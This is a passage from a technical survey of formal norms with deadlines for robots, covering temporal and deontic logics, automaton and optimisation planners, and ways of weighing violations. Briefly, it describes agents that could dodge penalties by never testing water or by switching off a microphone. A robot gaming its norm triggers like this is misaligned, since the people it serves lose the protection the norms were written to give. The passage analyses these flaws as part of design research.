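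Numbering the norms does not help with a duty that recurs, such as paying rent. Mellema and Dignum report that one logic of deadlines failed for such duties because its definition allowed no violation if the required action was carried out. It therefore could not represent a tenant who misses February's rent and pays March's. Their own logic labels each violation with the norm, the agent and the time, and distinguishes doing something forbidden from failing to do something required. A violation of one norm can then trigger another norm. In their example, someone who drops litter in a plaza must pick it up within a few time steps or pay a fine.

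For a robot, the sanction can be a numerical penalty. Neufeld and colleagues penalise a learning agent for violating norms instead of rewarding it for compliance (a later section covers how). An LTLf formula specifies when a norm is violated, and the penalty gives the agent a reason to avoid violating it. No formula needs to mean "obligatory", but the agent will still violate a norm if it gains more than the penalty by doing so.

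### Logics with an obligation operator

Other researchers add an obligation operator to a temporal logic. The three logics below use branching time, in which what ought to happen and what does happen can belong to different futures.

Normative Temporal Logic, by Ågotnes, van der Hoek and colleagues, in *On the Logic of Normative Systems*, is based on a branching-time logic called CTL, which has operators for "on all paths" and "on some path". They replace these with Oₙ and Pₙ, where n names a set of norms. In effect, n is a list of forbidden steps between states:

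- Oₙφ is true at a state if φ is true on every path from there that takes no forbidden step.
- Pₙφ is true at a state if φ is true on at least one such path.

Let n forbid every step into a state where the firm collects medical information without an order. Then Oₙ G(¬C → ¬D) is true at the first step of the first firm's trace, even though the firm later collects the information without an order. Labels also let conflicting sets of rules coexist. If the house rules h require a dose tonight and the hospital's rules k forbid one, then Oₕ applies to "a dose tonight" and Oₖ to "no dose tonight", and the two statements do not contradict each other. The logic requires every state to have at least one step that isn't forbidden, so a single set of norms can never forbid all of the agent's options, though real norms sometimes do.

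Broersen, Dignum and colleagues (2004), in *Designing a Deontic Logic of Deadlines*, combine Anderson's idea with a deadline. Their operator O(ρ ≤ δ) means that ρ is obligatory before or at δ. They define it as ¬E(¬ρ U (¬ρ ∧ δ ∧ ¬V)), where E means "on some possible future". The formula means that in every possible future where the deadline comes and ρ has not happened by then, there is a violation at the deadline. If medicine is due by dinner, any future in which dinner comes first must contain a violation at dinner. A dose at the same step as dinner counts as on time.

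The definition has the awkward consequence that a robot can be obliged to do something simply because it is certain to do it. If a cleaning robot's program makes it vacuum before dinner in every possible future, then no future exists in which dinner comes first, so the definition is satisfied without any violation.

In *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024) derive obligations from what is best for the agent. They use a STIT logic, named after "sees to it that". An agent sees to it that φ if it takes an action that guarantees φ. It ought to see to it that φ if every optimal action guarantees φ. An optimal action has the highest expected value, assuming the agent makes the best choices afterwards.

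In their example, one action is worth 7.5 and guarantees an outcome B, so the agent ought to see to it that B. The other action is worth 7 and leads to a second choice, at which the agent can secure an outcome A. If A were worth 10, the second action would be optimal, but it would still not guarantee A, because the agent could choose badly afterwards. They therefore add a strategic version, which bases obligation on what every optimal policy guarantees. Under that version, the agent ought to see to it that A.

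The logic can attach probabilities to obligations. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas describe a drone that carries biohazardous material to a hospital in windy conditions and should stay away from a playground. It is obligated to ensure that it avoids the playground with a probability of at least 0.75. One algorithm checks whether an agent has a given obligation, and another adjusts the agent's policy until the policy satisfies the obligation's content.

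The second algorithm is needed because the logic derives an agent's obligations from its rewards. The drone gets 10 points at the hospital and loses one point everywhere else, so its rewards give it no particular reason to avoid the playground. If its best route passes the playground, the drone has no obligation under this logic to avoid it. By the same rule, a home-care robot rewarded only for a full battery ought to stay on its charger while the smoke alarm sounds. The logic is therefore good for finding out what a reward function obliges an agent to do, but the designer still has to supply the norm.

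Work on such operators continues, for example in *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems* (2025).

### What a robot builder loses with formulas alone

Violation specifications are enough for the home-care robot's three norms, which contain no permissions and do not conflict, but problems start when more norms are added.

If the carer allows the robot to vacuum at night when there is broken glass on the floor, the builder can write this exception into N2 as G(sleep → (wake R (quiet ∨ glass))). If the landlord later bans noise after ten, that ban gets its own formula, and LTL has no rule for deciding whether the carer's exception applies to it. An LTL formula can leave an act unforbidden, but it cannot show whether somebody expressly allowed the act or nobody thought about it. In defeasible deontic logic, the permission is a separate statement, which the builder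 can rank above one ban and below another. Neufeld's alternative is to write every exception into every norm it affects, which is tedious but possible.

Conflicting norms cause a similar problem. If the family forbids phone calls between midnight and six, no trace with a smoke alarm at 02:00 satisfies both that ban and N1. A planner that has to satisfy both formulas will find no plan, and LTL cannot express that the robot has two duties and that one matters more. Adding an obligation operator does not automatically solve this. Most deontic logics assume that if something is obligatory, its opposite is not, so the two norms would still contradict each other. The builder needs a logic that tolerates conflicts, like Normative Temporal Logic with its labels, or one that resolves them by ranking the rules.

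The easiest loss to miss is the difference between "ought" and "will". Suppose a robot keeps its norms and its knowledge of the world in one set of formulas. If the set contains both the norm "always quiet" and the fact that the vacuum ran at 23:00, it is contradictory, and in classical logic any conclusion follows from a contradiction, including that no alarm is sounding. A monitor avoids this by storing the norms separately and testing the log against them, so the "ought" lies in how the program uses the formula.

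That separation is harder to maintain when the robot has to reason about norms that apply to other people. If the robot's model represents "the carer locks the medicine cabinet" as "the cabinet is always locked", the robot will never check the cabinet, so it won't notice when the carer leaves it unlocked.

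## How does a robot plan under timed norms?

A monitor checks a log after the fact, whereas a planner has to choose actions whose log will satisfy the formula. To do this, the planner needs a model of what the robot can do and how the world might respond. Planning is a search problem if the model is a graph of rooms, and an optimisation problem if it consists of equations of motion.

### Pairing the world with an automaton

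Tumova and colleagues describe the standard method for graphs in four steps:

1. Translate the formula into an automaton.
2. Pair every state of the world with every state of the automaton, which gives a larger graph called the product.
3. Search the product for a path that the automaton accepts.
4. Read the robot's actions off that path.

A shortened version of N1, "call within 3 steps of the alarm", is written G(alarm → F[0, 3] call). Its automaton has five states, three of which represent the number of steps left to call. The table gives the next state for each thing that can happen at a step.

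| Current state | The robot calls | The alarm starts, no call | Neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing due | Nothing due | 3 left | Nothing due |
| 3 left | Nothing due | 2 left | 2 left |
| 2 left | Nothing due | 1 left | 1 left |
| 1 left | Nothing due | Violated | Violated |
| Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated |

A second alarm does not add time, just as a repeated reminder does not. On the good trace (–, alarm, –, –, call), the automaton passes through "nothing due", "3 left", "2 left", "1 left" and "nothing due". On the bad trace (–, alarm, –, –, –, call), it reaches "violated" at the fifth step and stays there, so the late call has no effect.

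Suppose the home has a bedroom, a corridor and a hall in a row, and the robot has a phone signal only in the hall. Moving to the next room takes one step, and so does calling. The product has 3 × 5 = 15 states, such as (bedroom, 3 left). If the alarm starts while the robot is in the bedroom, only one path through the product avoids a violation: (bedroom, 3 left), (corridor, 2 left), (hall, 1 left), (hall, nothing due).

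If there is also a bathroom beyond the bedroom, no path from the bathroom satisfies the norm. The robot does not control when the alarm starts, so to guarantee compliance, a planner treats the alarm as an opponent's move in a game. A winning strategy never enters the bathroom, even on nights when no alarm sounds, so a deadline can restrict a robot long before its trigger occurs.

When moves can fail, the world is an MDP and so is the product. Suppose each move succeeds with probability 0.95 and otherwise leaves the robot where it was. A planner can work backwards from the deadline:

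- From (hall, 1 left) or (hall, 2 left), the robot keeps the norm with probability 1, by calling.
- From (corridor, 2 left), it has time for one attempt to reach the hall, so the probability is 0.95.
- From (corridor, 3 left), it has time for two attempts, so the probability is 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975.
- From (bedroom, 3 left), both moves must succeed at the first attempt, so the probability is 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025.

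The resulting policy depends on the automaton state as well as the room. Ding, Smith and colleagues solve this kind of problem for full LTL in *LTL Control in Uncertain Environments with Probabilistic Satisfaction Guarantees* (2011). Their robot moves between regions with noisy sensors and actuators, and it must be in a region to tell whether a proposition is true there.

Full LTL takes more computation than this example suggests. Tumova and colleagues note that the automaton can be exponentially larger than the formula, though it is usually much smaller in practice. If the model includes chance, the automaton must also be deterministic (only one possible next state for each input), and for some formulas this makes the growth doubly exponential. The five-state automaton above is deterministic.

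### What deadlines cost

The automaton for "call within d steps" has d + 2 states. With a step every second, N1's deadline of 120 seconds needs 120 counting states. Three such norms with different triggers can have all their counts running at once, which gives up to 120³ = 1,728,000 combinations. The planner must pair each combination with each state of the world, so a map with 100 positions brings the product to up to about 173 million states.

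This is the worst case. If two of the norms share a trigger, their counts start together and most of the combinations never arise. A planner can also build the product as it searches and skip the states it cannot reach.

Longer time steps are the simplest way to reduce the number of states. With a step every 10 seconds, each norm needs 12 counting states and three norms need 12³ = 1,728 combinations. But the timing becomes less precise. If the robot records each event at the next multiple of 10 seconds, an alarm at 02:00:01 counts as 02:00:10, and a call at 02:02:09 counts as 02:02:10. The automaton counts 12 steps and accepts the call, although the robot took 128 seconds. Lowering the limit to 11 steps guarantees a call in less than 120 seconds, but it also rejects some calls that are on time, such as one at 02:02:01 after an alarm at 02:00:10.

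A timed automaton uses a clock instead of counting states. For N1 it needs the states "no call due", "call due" and "violated". The alarm moves it to "call due" and sets the clock to zero, and a call moves it back if the clock shows at most 120 seconds. Tumova and colleagues report that planners can obtain timed automata from formulas in MITL, a version of MTL that does not allow time bounds of a single instant. The robot model must then also include time, such as how long each move takes. The planner still has to search over clock values, but it can treat a range of them as one case. For example, if the trip to the hall takes 40 seconds, the planner only has to check whether the clock shows more than 80 seconds at the start of the trip.

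### Planning over continuous motion

A graph of rooms leaves out how fast a robot can accelerate or how close it passes to a chair. Planners that need such details choose a number for each motor command at each step, minimising a quantity such as energy use, subject to constraints that describe how the robot moves. Adding an STL formula to these constraints is difficult because they must all hold together, while a formula such as "Be in the hall at some point in the next two minutes" can offer a choice of moments. Raman, Donzé and colleagues (2017), in *Model Predictive Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, express such choices with extra variables that can only be 0 or 1.

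Suppose the phone signal starts 10 metres down a straight corridor and the robot is at 0 metres when the alarm sounds. It can cover up to 4 metres in each step of 30 seconds, and the call itself takes no time. N1 then requires the robot to be at 10 metres or beyond at one of the steps 0 to 4. Let xₜ be its position at step t, and let zₜ be a yes-or-no variable that stands for "the robot calls at step t". Two kinds of constraint are enough:

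- xₜ ≥ 10 − 1000 × (1 − zₜ), for each step t
- z₀ + z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + z₄ ≥ 1

If zₜ is 1, the first constraint becomes xₜ ≥ 10. If zₜ is 0, it becomes xₜ ≥ −990, which is always true. The second constraint makes the solver choose at least one step for the call.

The robot can reach the signal at step 3 at the earliest. If the cost is the sum of the squared distances covered in each step, it is about 33 for arriving at step 3 and 25 for arriving at step 4. The solver therefore chooses step 4, and the robot calls at the deadline. The formula is true whether the robot calls then or earlier, so any preference for spare time has to go into the cost, as the section on lateness explains.

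Maintenance obligations take less computation. While the resident sleeps, N2 requires noise of at most 45 dB at every step, so the planner has a list of ordinary constraints and must satisfy all of them. Raman and colleagues prove that formulas built only from linear statements, "and" and "always" need no yes-or-no variables. If the rest of the problem is convex, as it is for linear motion and a linear objective, an algorithm can solve it in polynomial time.

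The yes-or-no variables limit the robot's horizon, or how far ahead it can plan. Standard encodings use one variable for each basic statement at each step, and solving time can grow exponentially with the number of variables. For this reason, *Robust Temporal Logic Model Predictive Control* (2015) restricts real-time use to small systems.

*Mixed-Integer Programming for Signal Temporal Logic with Fewer Binary Variables* (Kurtz and Lin, 2022) reduces the number of yes-or-no variables by writing the choice in binary. With one-second steps, N1 allows 121 moments for the call. Seven yes-or-no variables are enough to number them, since they give 128 combinations. Kurtz and Lin compared the two encodings on a laptop, using a simulated robot that moves around a flat area.

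| Task | Standard, 25 steps | New, 25 steps | Standard, 50 steps | New, 50 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stay at one of two targets, then reach a goal | 0.7 s | 0.6 s | 749 s | 13 s |
| Reach a goal through narrow passages | 2.3 s | 5.9 s | 169 s | 158 s |
| Visit one target from each of five groups | 3.4 s | 16.8 s | over 7,500 s | 2,666 s |
| Collect keys before passing doors | 8.5 s | 8.8 s | over 7,500 s | 1,392 s |

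The new encoding was faster on all four tasks at 50 steps but slower on three of them at 25 steps. Even with it, planning 50 seconds of motion took up to 44 minutes. N1 alone is far easier than these tasks, but N3 can take up 15 minutes, which would need 900 one-second steps.

Faster methods have other drawbacks. Tumova and colleagues describe solvers that replace the yes-or-no choice with a smooth approximation. These scale better, but they need a good first guess and may find a poor plan or none. Another method, the control barrier function, works without a plan. For the corridor, the designer could require the robot to be at least t/12 metres along after t seconds, so that it must have covered 5 metres after one minute and 10 metres after two. At each moment a small calculation adjusts the robot's command just enough to satisfy this rule. Such methods handle only some STL formulas, and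 they have particular difficulty with "or", as in N3, which can be met by a dose in time or by a notice.

### Replanning and formula progression

A plan made at 20:00 may be useless by 20:05 because somebody has closed a door. Raman and colleagues therefore have the robot plan over a fixed horizon, carry out only the first action, observe the result and plan again. The horizon must reach the latest time the formula can refer to. Their example, G[0, 10] F[1, 6] φ, needs a horizon of 10 + 6 = 16 time units.

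For a norm that applies forever, such as G(alarm → F[0, 2 min] call), one method plans over twice the norm's bound and records past actions, so that a new plan cannot drop a duty that an earlier step created. The robot provably satisfies the norm forever if the solver finds a plan at every step and the forecast of outside events is perfect. No robot has such a forecast for a smoke alarm. A robot that replans only when the alarm sounds may already be somewhere, such as the bathroom, where it cannot call within two minutes.

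Before it can replan, the robot needs to know what it still owes. Formula progression works this out by rewriting the formula after each step. *Planning With Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)* (2019) defines the progressed formula as what must hold at the next step for the original formula to hold now, and credits the rules to Bacchus and Kabanza. The section on present-state rules used the same idea to count down a deadline. The main rules are:

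| Formula | What remains after a step |
| --- | --- |
| call | "true" if the robot called at this step, otherwise "false" |
| X φ | φ |
| F[0, d] φ | what remains of φ, or F[0, d − 1] φ |
| G φ | what remains of φ, and G φ |
| φ U ψ | what remains of ψ, or else both what remains of φ and φ U ψ |

When d is 0, only the first half of the third rule applies. For the shortened N1, a step with an alarm and no call leaves F[0, 2] call ∧ G(alarm → F[0, 3] call). This is the automaton's state "3 left", since the robot can still call at any of the next three steps. A planner can therefore use progression to build only the automaton states it reaches.

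The rewritten formula also needs simplifying. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) gives the example of F a at a step where a is true. The rules produce "true or (true and F a)", which a program has to reduce to "true". Simplifying harder cases takes more than the identities of propositional logic.

Incomplete simplification can hide a conflict between norms. Suppose an alarm goes off at 02:00, during the family's ban on phone calls between midnight and six. The remaining formula then includes both G[0, 4 h] ¬call and F[0, 2 min] call. Neither is false by itself, so a program that checks them separately reports nothing until the two minutes are up. If the program recognises the contradiction, the robot can ask the family at once.

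A formula may also be logically satisfiable but impossible for the robot to satisfy, given how it can move. *Sleep When Everything Looks Fine* (2023) combines the remaining formula with a model of motion to find the feasible set, the states from which the robot can still satisfy that formula. In the three-room home, the feasible set with two steps left contains only the corridor and the hall.

Some robots act on norms without planning ahead. *Agent Reasoning for Norm Compliance* (van Riemsdijk, Dennis and colleagues, 2013) adds norms to whatever decision-making a robot already has. In its example, after surveying a room and before moving to another, a search-and-rescue robot must tell the other searchers that it has surveyed the room. The method translates this norm into rules about single steps, with a marker called "waiting" that stays on until the robot has sent the message. While the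 marker is on, the method blocks the robot from leaving. It can also insert an action that a norm requires but the robot would not have chosen.

This takes little computation, and the robot can adopt a new norm while it is running. But van Riemsdijk, Dennis and colleagues (2015) acknowledge in *A Semantic Framework for Socially Adaptive Agents* that checking one step at a time can lead the robot into a dead end. If the alarm starts while the robot is in the bedroom, it can stay there for two more steps without breaking a rule. At the third step the rules require a call, which the robot cannot make from the bedroom.

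### When one norm is already lost

Probabilistic planners, such as the one by Ding and colleagues, usually maximise the probability that the whole formula holds. This works well for a mission such as "deliver the sample and return", which either succeeds or fails, but poorly for norms, because a robot that has broken one norm is still bound by the others.

Suppose the home-care robot plans its night to maximize the probability of satisfying the single formula N1 ∧ N2 ∧ "medicine within 10 minutes". By 20:11 it has missed the medicine deadline, so that probability is zero whatever it does next. Every policy now has the same value, so the planner cannot rank a quiet night above a noisy one, or calling the emergency line at 02:00 above not calling. In the automaton, every path from "violated" stays in "violated".

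Other methods have the same problem. In *Sleep When Everything Looks Fine*, the feasible set becomes empty once the robot misses one time window, because the overall task has failed. An optimiser that treats the formula as a hard constraint then finds no solution. According to *Probabilistic Motion Planning under Temporal Tasks and Soft Constraints* (2017), most related methods return nothing when the probability of satisfying the task is zero. Some papers exclude this case by assumption. For example, *Reinforcement Learning Based Temporal Logic Control with Maximum Probabilistic Satisfaction* (2020) assumes that at least one policy has a non-zero chance of success.

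The aim can lead to a poor plan even before anything has gone wrong. Suppose plan A keeps N1 and N2 with probability 0.5 and otherwise breaks both, while plan B keeps both with probability 0.4 and otherwise breaks only N2. The planner chooses A because it is more likely to keep both norms, although B never misses an emergency call and breaks N2 only slightly more often (with probability 0.6 rather than 0.5).

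The problem gets worse over long periods. A robot that keeps all its norms on 99% of nights, independently from night to night, has only about a 2.6% chance of keeping them for a whole year. Over an endless run the chance is zero, just as it is for a robot that fails every second night, so the planner cannot distinguish the two.

A better aim must give credit for the norms the robot can still keep. *Optimal Probabilistic Motion Planning with Potential Infeasible LTL Constraints* (2020) gives the example of a robot that must keep visiting two bases while avoiding obstacles. If obstacles surround the first base, the robot should go on visiting the second. The method measures violations as an average cost over time, which stays finite on an endless run and so distinguishes the two robots. The next section covers how planners weigh the violations they accept.

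### Recent work with robots

Tumova and colleagues' survey, published in June 2026, concludes that many of the best current systems are hierarchical, with a discrete planner for the order of tasks and continuous methods for the motion. It also warns that the guarantees often rest on strong assumptions, such as an exact model of the robot and its surroundings. In one of its case studies, an underwater vehicle must be in a given area throughout the interval from 7 to 8 time units. Because the strength of the current is hard to estimate in advance, the method computes the strongest disturbance under which the vehicle can still satisfy the formula. An operator can compare that with the conditions at sea before launch.

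Much of the new work concerns foundation models, large pretrained models that turn instructions and camera images into actions. Quartey's thesis of October 2026 includes LIMP, a system that translates spoken-style instructions into explicit task constraints. A person can inspect these constraints before the robot plans to satisfy them. *Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models* (Yüksel and Aksaray, 2026) points out that LIMP uses LTL, which cannot directly express time bounds on measured quantities.

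One method enforces a signal temporal logic (STL) formula while a foundation model pursues a different task. At each step, the model gives a probability to every possible action, such as moving 0.2 metres forward or turning by 30 degrees. For each action, the method simulates the robot taking it and then following a backup policy trained to satisfy the formula. It removes every action after which the backup policy would fail, and rescales the remaining probabilities. For example, if the model gives "forward" 0.6, "left" 0.3 and "back" 0.1, and "forward" would make the robot miss a deadline, then "left" gets 0.75 and "back" gets 0.25. Simulating ahead lets the method handle deadlines, whereas an earlier method that checks only one step ahead can keep a robot out of a room but cannot get it to a charger in time.

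Yüksel and Aksaray prove that the robot always satisfies the formula if the model of its motion is exact and the backup policy can satisfy the formula from the starting position. In one simulated test, the robot had to find an alarm clock, with one in the bedroom and another in the bathroom. The first formula was F[0, 150] G[0, 10] charger ∧ G[0, 160] ¬bedroom, which means reaching the charger within 150 steps, staying there for 10 more, and keeping out of the bedroom through step 160. The robot charged, then found the clock in the bathroom.

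A larger test required the robot to visit three regions within 180 steps and avoid two others while looking for a laptop. Yüksel and Aksaray combined three foundation models with two ways of training the backup policy, and ran each combination 200 times. The robot satisfied the formula in every run with the method and in no run without it. The table shows how often it also found the laptop.

| Foundation model | Without the method | With the first backup policy | With the second backup policy |
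| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SPOC | 81.5% | 71.5% | 59.0% |
| PoliFormer | 100% | 97.5% | 85.0% |
| FLaRe | 100% | 99.0% | 95.5% |

Performance fell by 1 to 22.5 percentage points. Yüksel and Aksaray suggest that the second backup policy can recover from fewer situations, so the method has to remove more actions. SPOC, which learned only by imitating demonstrations, had the largest drop.

The proof predicts a perfect score for the formula when the motion model matches the simulator, so the score does not show how a physical robot with slipping wheels would do. The score of zero without the method is also a weak comparison, because nobody told the foundation models about the three regions. A fairer baseline would have included the requirement in the instruction. The deadlines in these tests all run from the start of the task, and the house contains no moving people. A norm like N1, whose trigger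 can come at any moment, would be a harder test, because the backup policy would have to be able to reach the phone in time from wherever the robot was.

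## How are violations counted and weighed when not every norm can be kept?

A planner that has to accept some violations needs a way to compare them, and the result depends on what it counts as one violation. In the home-care log, the vacuum ran at 50 dB for two minutes while the resident slept. That is one broken norm (N2), one broken instance of N2 (one night's sleep), or 120 loud steps if the robot samples every second. A new instance begins each time the norm's trigger occurs, which here is the resident falling asleep. The table compares these units on the log and three variations.

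| What the robot does | Norms broken | Instances broken | Separate runs | Loud seconds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vacuums for 2 minutes at night, as in the log | 1 | 1 | 1 | 120 |
| Vacuums for 1 minute, stops, then vacuums for 1 more | 1 | 1 | 2 | 120 |
| Vacuums for 2 minutes at night and 2 during an afternoon nap | 1 | 2 | 2 | 240 |
| Vacuums for all 8 hours of the night | 1 | 1 | 1 | 28,800 |

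If violations are counted by norm or by instance, eight hours of noise are no worse than two minutes, so a robot that has started the vacuum gains nothing by turning it off. Counting seconds gives it a reason to stop. Counting seconds suits achievement obligations less well, because an agent misses a deadline at a single moment. The late medicine is one violation in every column unless the designer also measures how late it was, which a later section covers.

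*Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) defines three scores for each rule. The first covers one instance at a single moment, such as one pedestrian the car passes. The second covers that instance over the whole drive, and the third combines all instances. Each score lies between 0 and 1, and 0 means the car kept the rule.

An ordinary automaton counts only the first violation, because it never leaves the "violated" state. Neufeld and colleagues therefore reset it after each violation. For a punctual or achievement obligation, the automaton returns to its starting state, so a missed dose counts once. For a maintenance obligation, it returns to the state it was in just before the violation, so each loud second counts. However, the reset can drop a duty. If the reminder repeats and no medicine comes, the automaton records a violation when the first limit runs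 out, returns to "nothing due" and stops tracking the second limit. One version of the hand-written flags in an earlier section had the same problem.

### Penalties for each instance

Shams, De Vos and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)*, avoid this loss by giving each instance of a norm its own deadline. Each norm has a triggering action, an action the agent must then perform or avoid, a time limit and a penalty. A plan's utility is the total value of the goals it achieves, minus the penalty for every instance it violates.

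In their example, a software agent plans the response to an earthquake. Running a hospital is worth 25 and organising a survivors' camp is worth 18. One norm forbids building a shelter within 3 time units of detecting a shock, with a penalty of 5. The other requires the agent to stop distributing water within 2 time units of detecting poison in it, with a penalty of 10. They compare three plans:

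- Plan 1 runs only the hospital and scores 25.
- Plan 2 achieves both goals but violates two instances of the ban on building, so it scores 25 + 18 − 5 − 5 = 33.
- Plan 3 achieves both goals without a violation and scores 43.

Plan 2 builds only one shelter. It incurs the penalty twice because it detects a shock twice shortly before building starts. If the penalty were 10 and plan 3 were not available, the decision would depend on how violations are counted. Plan 2 would score 23 with a penalty for each instance, which is worse than plan 1, but 33 with one penalty for the norm.

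The triggers are the agent's own actions, which creates a bad incentive. The agent can avoid the penalty by never testing the water, because then it never has to stop distributing it. A home-care robot would have the same incentive to switch off its microphone if N1's trigger were "the robot hears the alarm".

### Suspending a norm for one step

Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, penalize violations step by step. Each norm is an LTL formula with a weight, and the world is an MDP. As in the previous section, the planner combines the world with one automaton per norm. At every step the robot chooses an ordinary action and whether to keep or suspend each norm. If it keeps a norm, that norm's automaton reads the step as usual. If it suspends the norm, the automaton stays in its current state, as though the step had not happened, and the robot incurs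 a penalty equal to the norm's weight.

The planner then looks for the policy with the lowest expected total penalty. Suspending a norm t steps from now adds γᵗ times the norm's weight to the total, where γ is 0.99 in the tests. This discount keeps the total finite even when the robot has to break a norm forever. For example, suspending a norm of weight 1 at every step gives a total of 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100.

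Because actions can fail, the robot also revises its past choices. After each step, it uses what has actually happened to work out which earlier steps to treat as suspended for the lowest penalty. If a stuck door makes it miss the emergency call, it can treat N1 as suspended at the moment of the alarm and carry on, whereas the planners in the previous section had no goal they could still reach.

Kasenberg and Scheutz tested the method on a simulated vacuum robot with a limited battery. It shares two rooms with a person who wanders around and makes messes. The robot's norms are to keep the rooms clean (weight 1), not to talk to people while they are speaking (5), to avoid damage to itself (200) and not to let people get injured (40,000). Each scenario uses some or all of these norms.

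| Situation | Costs | What the robot did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The person keeps making ordinary messes | Some cost is unavoidable | Vacuumed for as long as it could, then recharged |
| A puddle would damage the robot but dries up in 3 steps | Wait: 1 + 0.99 + 0.9801 = 2.97. Vacuum: 200 | Waited, and cleaned the other room if necessary |
| Broken glass lies on the floor, and the robot cannot warn the person | Leave it for one step: 1 + 0.125 × 40,000 = 5,001. Vacuum: 200 | Vacuumed up the glass and was damaged |
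| Broken glass lies on the floor, and the robot can warn the person, who is on the phone | Warn and leave it: 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 + 100 = 103.96. Vacuum: 200 | Interrupted the call and left the glass there |

The 0.125 is the chance that the person walks into the room where the glass is during one step, and the 0.8 is the chance that the person is still on the phone when the robot arrives. The 100 in the last row is the penalty for never cleaning up the glass.

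The last decision depends on the discount. With γ = 0.999, the total penalty for leaving the glass forever would be 1,000 instead of 100, and the robot would vacuum it up. Discounting also shrinks the penalty for distant harm. An injury that is certain to happen in 600 steps has a penalty of 40,000 × 0.99⁶⁰⁰, or about 96, so the robot would accept it rather than never clean again. With one-second steps, that injury would be only ten minutes away.

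Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that discounting future wrongs is debatable. They consider two alternatives. Planning over a fixed number of steps is just as short-sighted. Minimising the average cost per step over an endless run ignores temporary violations, so one missed emergency call would not count.

The robot acts as its weights imply in the scenarios, but this does not show that the weights are right, since Kasenberg and Scheutz chose them and did not compare the robot's decisions with human judgments. The method also assumes that the robot knows all the probabilities in its world, and its computing time grows exponentially with the number of norms. With four norms, every ordinary action comes in 2⁴ = 16 versions, one for each combination of kept and suspended norms.

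### The same norm at two prices

*Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2018) defines the cost of a violation as the smallest discounted number of steps one would have to delete from the trace for the rest to satisfy the formula.

Suppose N2 is written as G(asleep → quiet), where "asleep" is true all night. The home-care log then satisfies it only if all 120 loud seconds are deleted. Earlier sections used G(sleep → (wake R quiet)), where "sleep" is true only at the moment when the resident falls asleep. Deleting the single second at 22:00:00 removes the trigger, and the rest of the log satisfies the formula. The full log violates both formulas, but before discounting, the violation has weight 120 under the first and 1 under the second. Under the second formula, the robot can suspend N2 for the second in which the resident falls asleep and then vacuum until morning.

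N1 has the same weakness. A missed call counts as one step whether the robot calls a second late or never, because deleting the alarm is always enough. With equal weights and no discount, two minutes of vacuuming would be 120 times as bad as ignoring a fire if the robot sampled every second, and 12 times as bad if it sampled every 10 seconds. This problem did not arise in the vacuum-robot tests because their norms are about lasting conditions, such as clean rooms.

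Kasenberg and Scheutz assume that how bad a violation is depends mainly on how long it lasts. They call this assumption critical and say it is probably false of real moral norms, but they expect their approach to work with other measures of how bad a violation is.

### Learning the weights from behaviour

*Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution* mainly addresses how to learn the weights from behaviour. The algorithm takes a list of possible norms and recordings of an agent's behaviour, and returns weights that add up to 1. It starts with trial weights, calculates how much violation each action would lead to, and derives a policy that strongly favours the actions that lead to the least. It then measures how far this policy differs from the recorded behaviour, adjusts the weights to reduce the difference, and repeats.

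The test uses a 3×3 grid. The agent starts in the bottom-left cell and should spend its time in the top-left cell, but a bad cell lies directly between them. Each move succeeds 80% of the time. The algorithm received ten runs of ten steps for each setting of the weights.

| True weights (be in the good cell, avoid the bad cell) | Demonstrated behaviour | Recovered weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5, 0.5 | Goes straight through the bad cell | 0.668, 0.332 |
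| 0.25, 0.75 | Goes around it through the centre | 0.324, 0.673 |
| 0.08, 0.92 | Goes around it by the right-hand side | 0.082, 0.898 |
| 0.06, 0.94 | Ignores the good cell and only avoids the bad one | 0, 0.934 |

The list also contained two false norms, "stay out of the good cell" and "stay in the bad cell". In the first three settings, they received almost no weight, and the recovered weights reproduced the demonstrator's policy exactly. In the last setting, "stay out of the good cell" received a weight of 0.066, and the resulting policy was wrong in some cells.

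The recovered weights differ from the true ones because only a range for their ratio can be inferred from behaviour. The agent takes the route through the centre whenever avoiding the bad cell matters between 1.82 and 9.5 times as much as being in the good one. Similarly, a robot that sees a carer vacuum up broken glass at night learns that the danger outweighs the noise, but not by how much.

The demonstrations came from Kasenberg and Scheutz's own planner, so the test does not show whether the method works on people, who may not weigh norms by counting steps. The algorithm also assumes that the demonstrator always acts optimally. If a tired carer once forgot to be quiet, the algorithm would infer that noise was permissible in that situation.

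### Minimum-violation planning

Planners for cars and mobile robots face the same problem, which *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) calls minimum-violation synthesis. Each rule has a penalty, and the planner looks for the behaviour with the smallest penalties so that it can formally justify any violation.

Tůmová, Reyes Castro and colleagues (2013), in *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications*, give each LTL formula a reward and look for the trace with the highest total reward for the formulas it satisfies. Their motivating example is a car that leaves its lane to pass a parked car. Suppose never hitting anything is worth 20, reaching the destination 10 and always staying in the right lane 3. Overtaking earns 20 + 10 = 30 and waiting behind the parked car earns 20 + 3 = 23, so the car overtakes. But the method counts each broken norm once, however long the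 violation lasts, so driving on the wrong side for the rest of the trip also earns 30.

Reyes Castro, Chaudhari and colleagues (2013) solve this in *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning* by measuring time. They too delete the parts of a trace that break a rule, but they multiply the duration of each deleted part by the rule's priority and add the results to get the "level of unsafety". Because this level depends on duration, it does not change when the robot samples more often.

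They also sort the rules into ranked sets. Within a set the planner adds the levels up, and between sets it uses lexicographic order, a strict ranking in which no gain on a lower set can make up for any loss on a higher one. Suppose the ban on collisions forms the top set, lane-keeping forms the lower set, and every rule has priority 1. The planner then compares these pairs of numbers:

| Plan | Collision | Lane-keeping |
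| --- | --- | --- |
| Overtake and return to the lane | 0 | 6 (out of the lane for 6 seconds) |
| Overtake and stay on the wrong side | 0 | 60 (out of the lane for 60 seconds) |
| Stay in the lane and scrape past the parked car | 1 (in contact for 1 second) | 0 |

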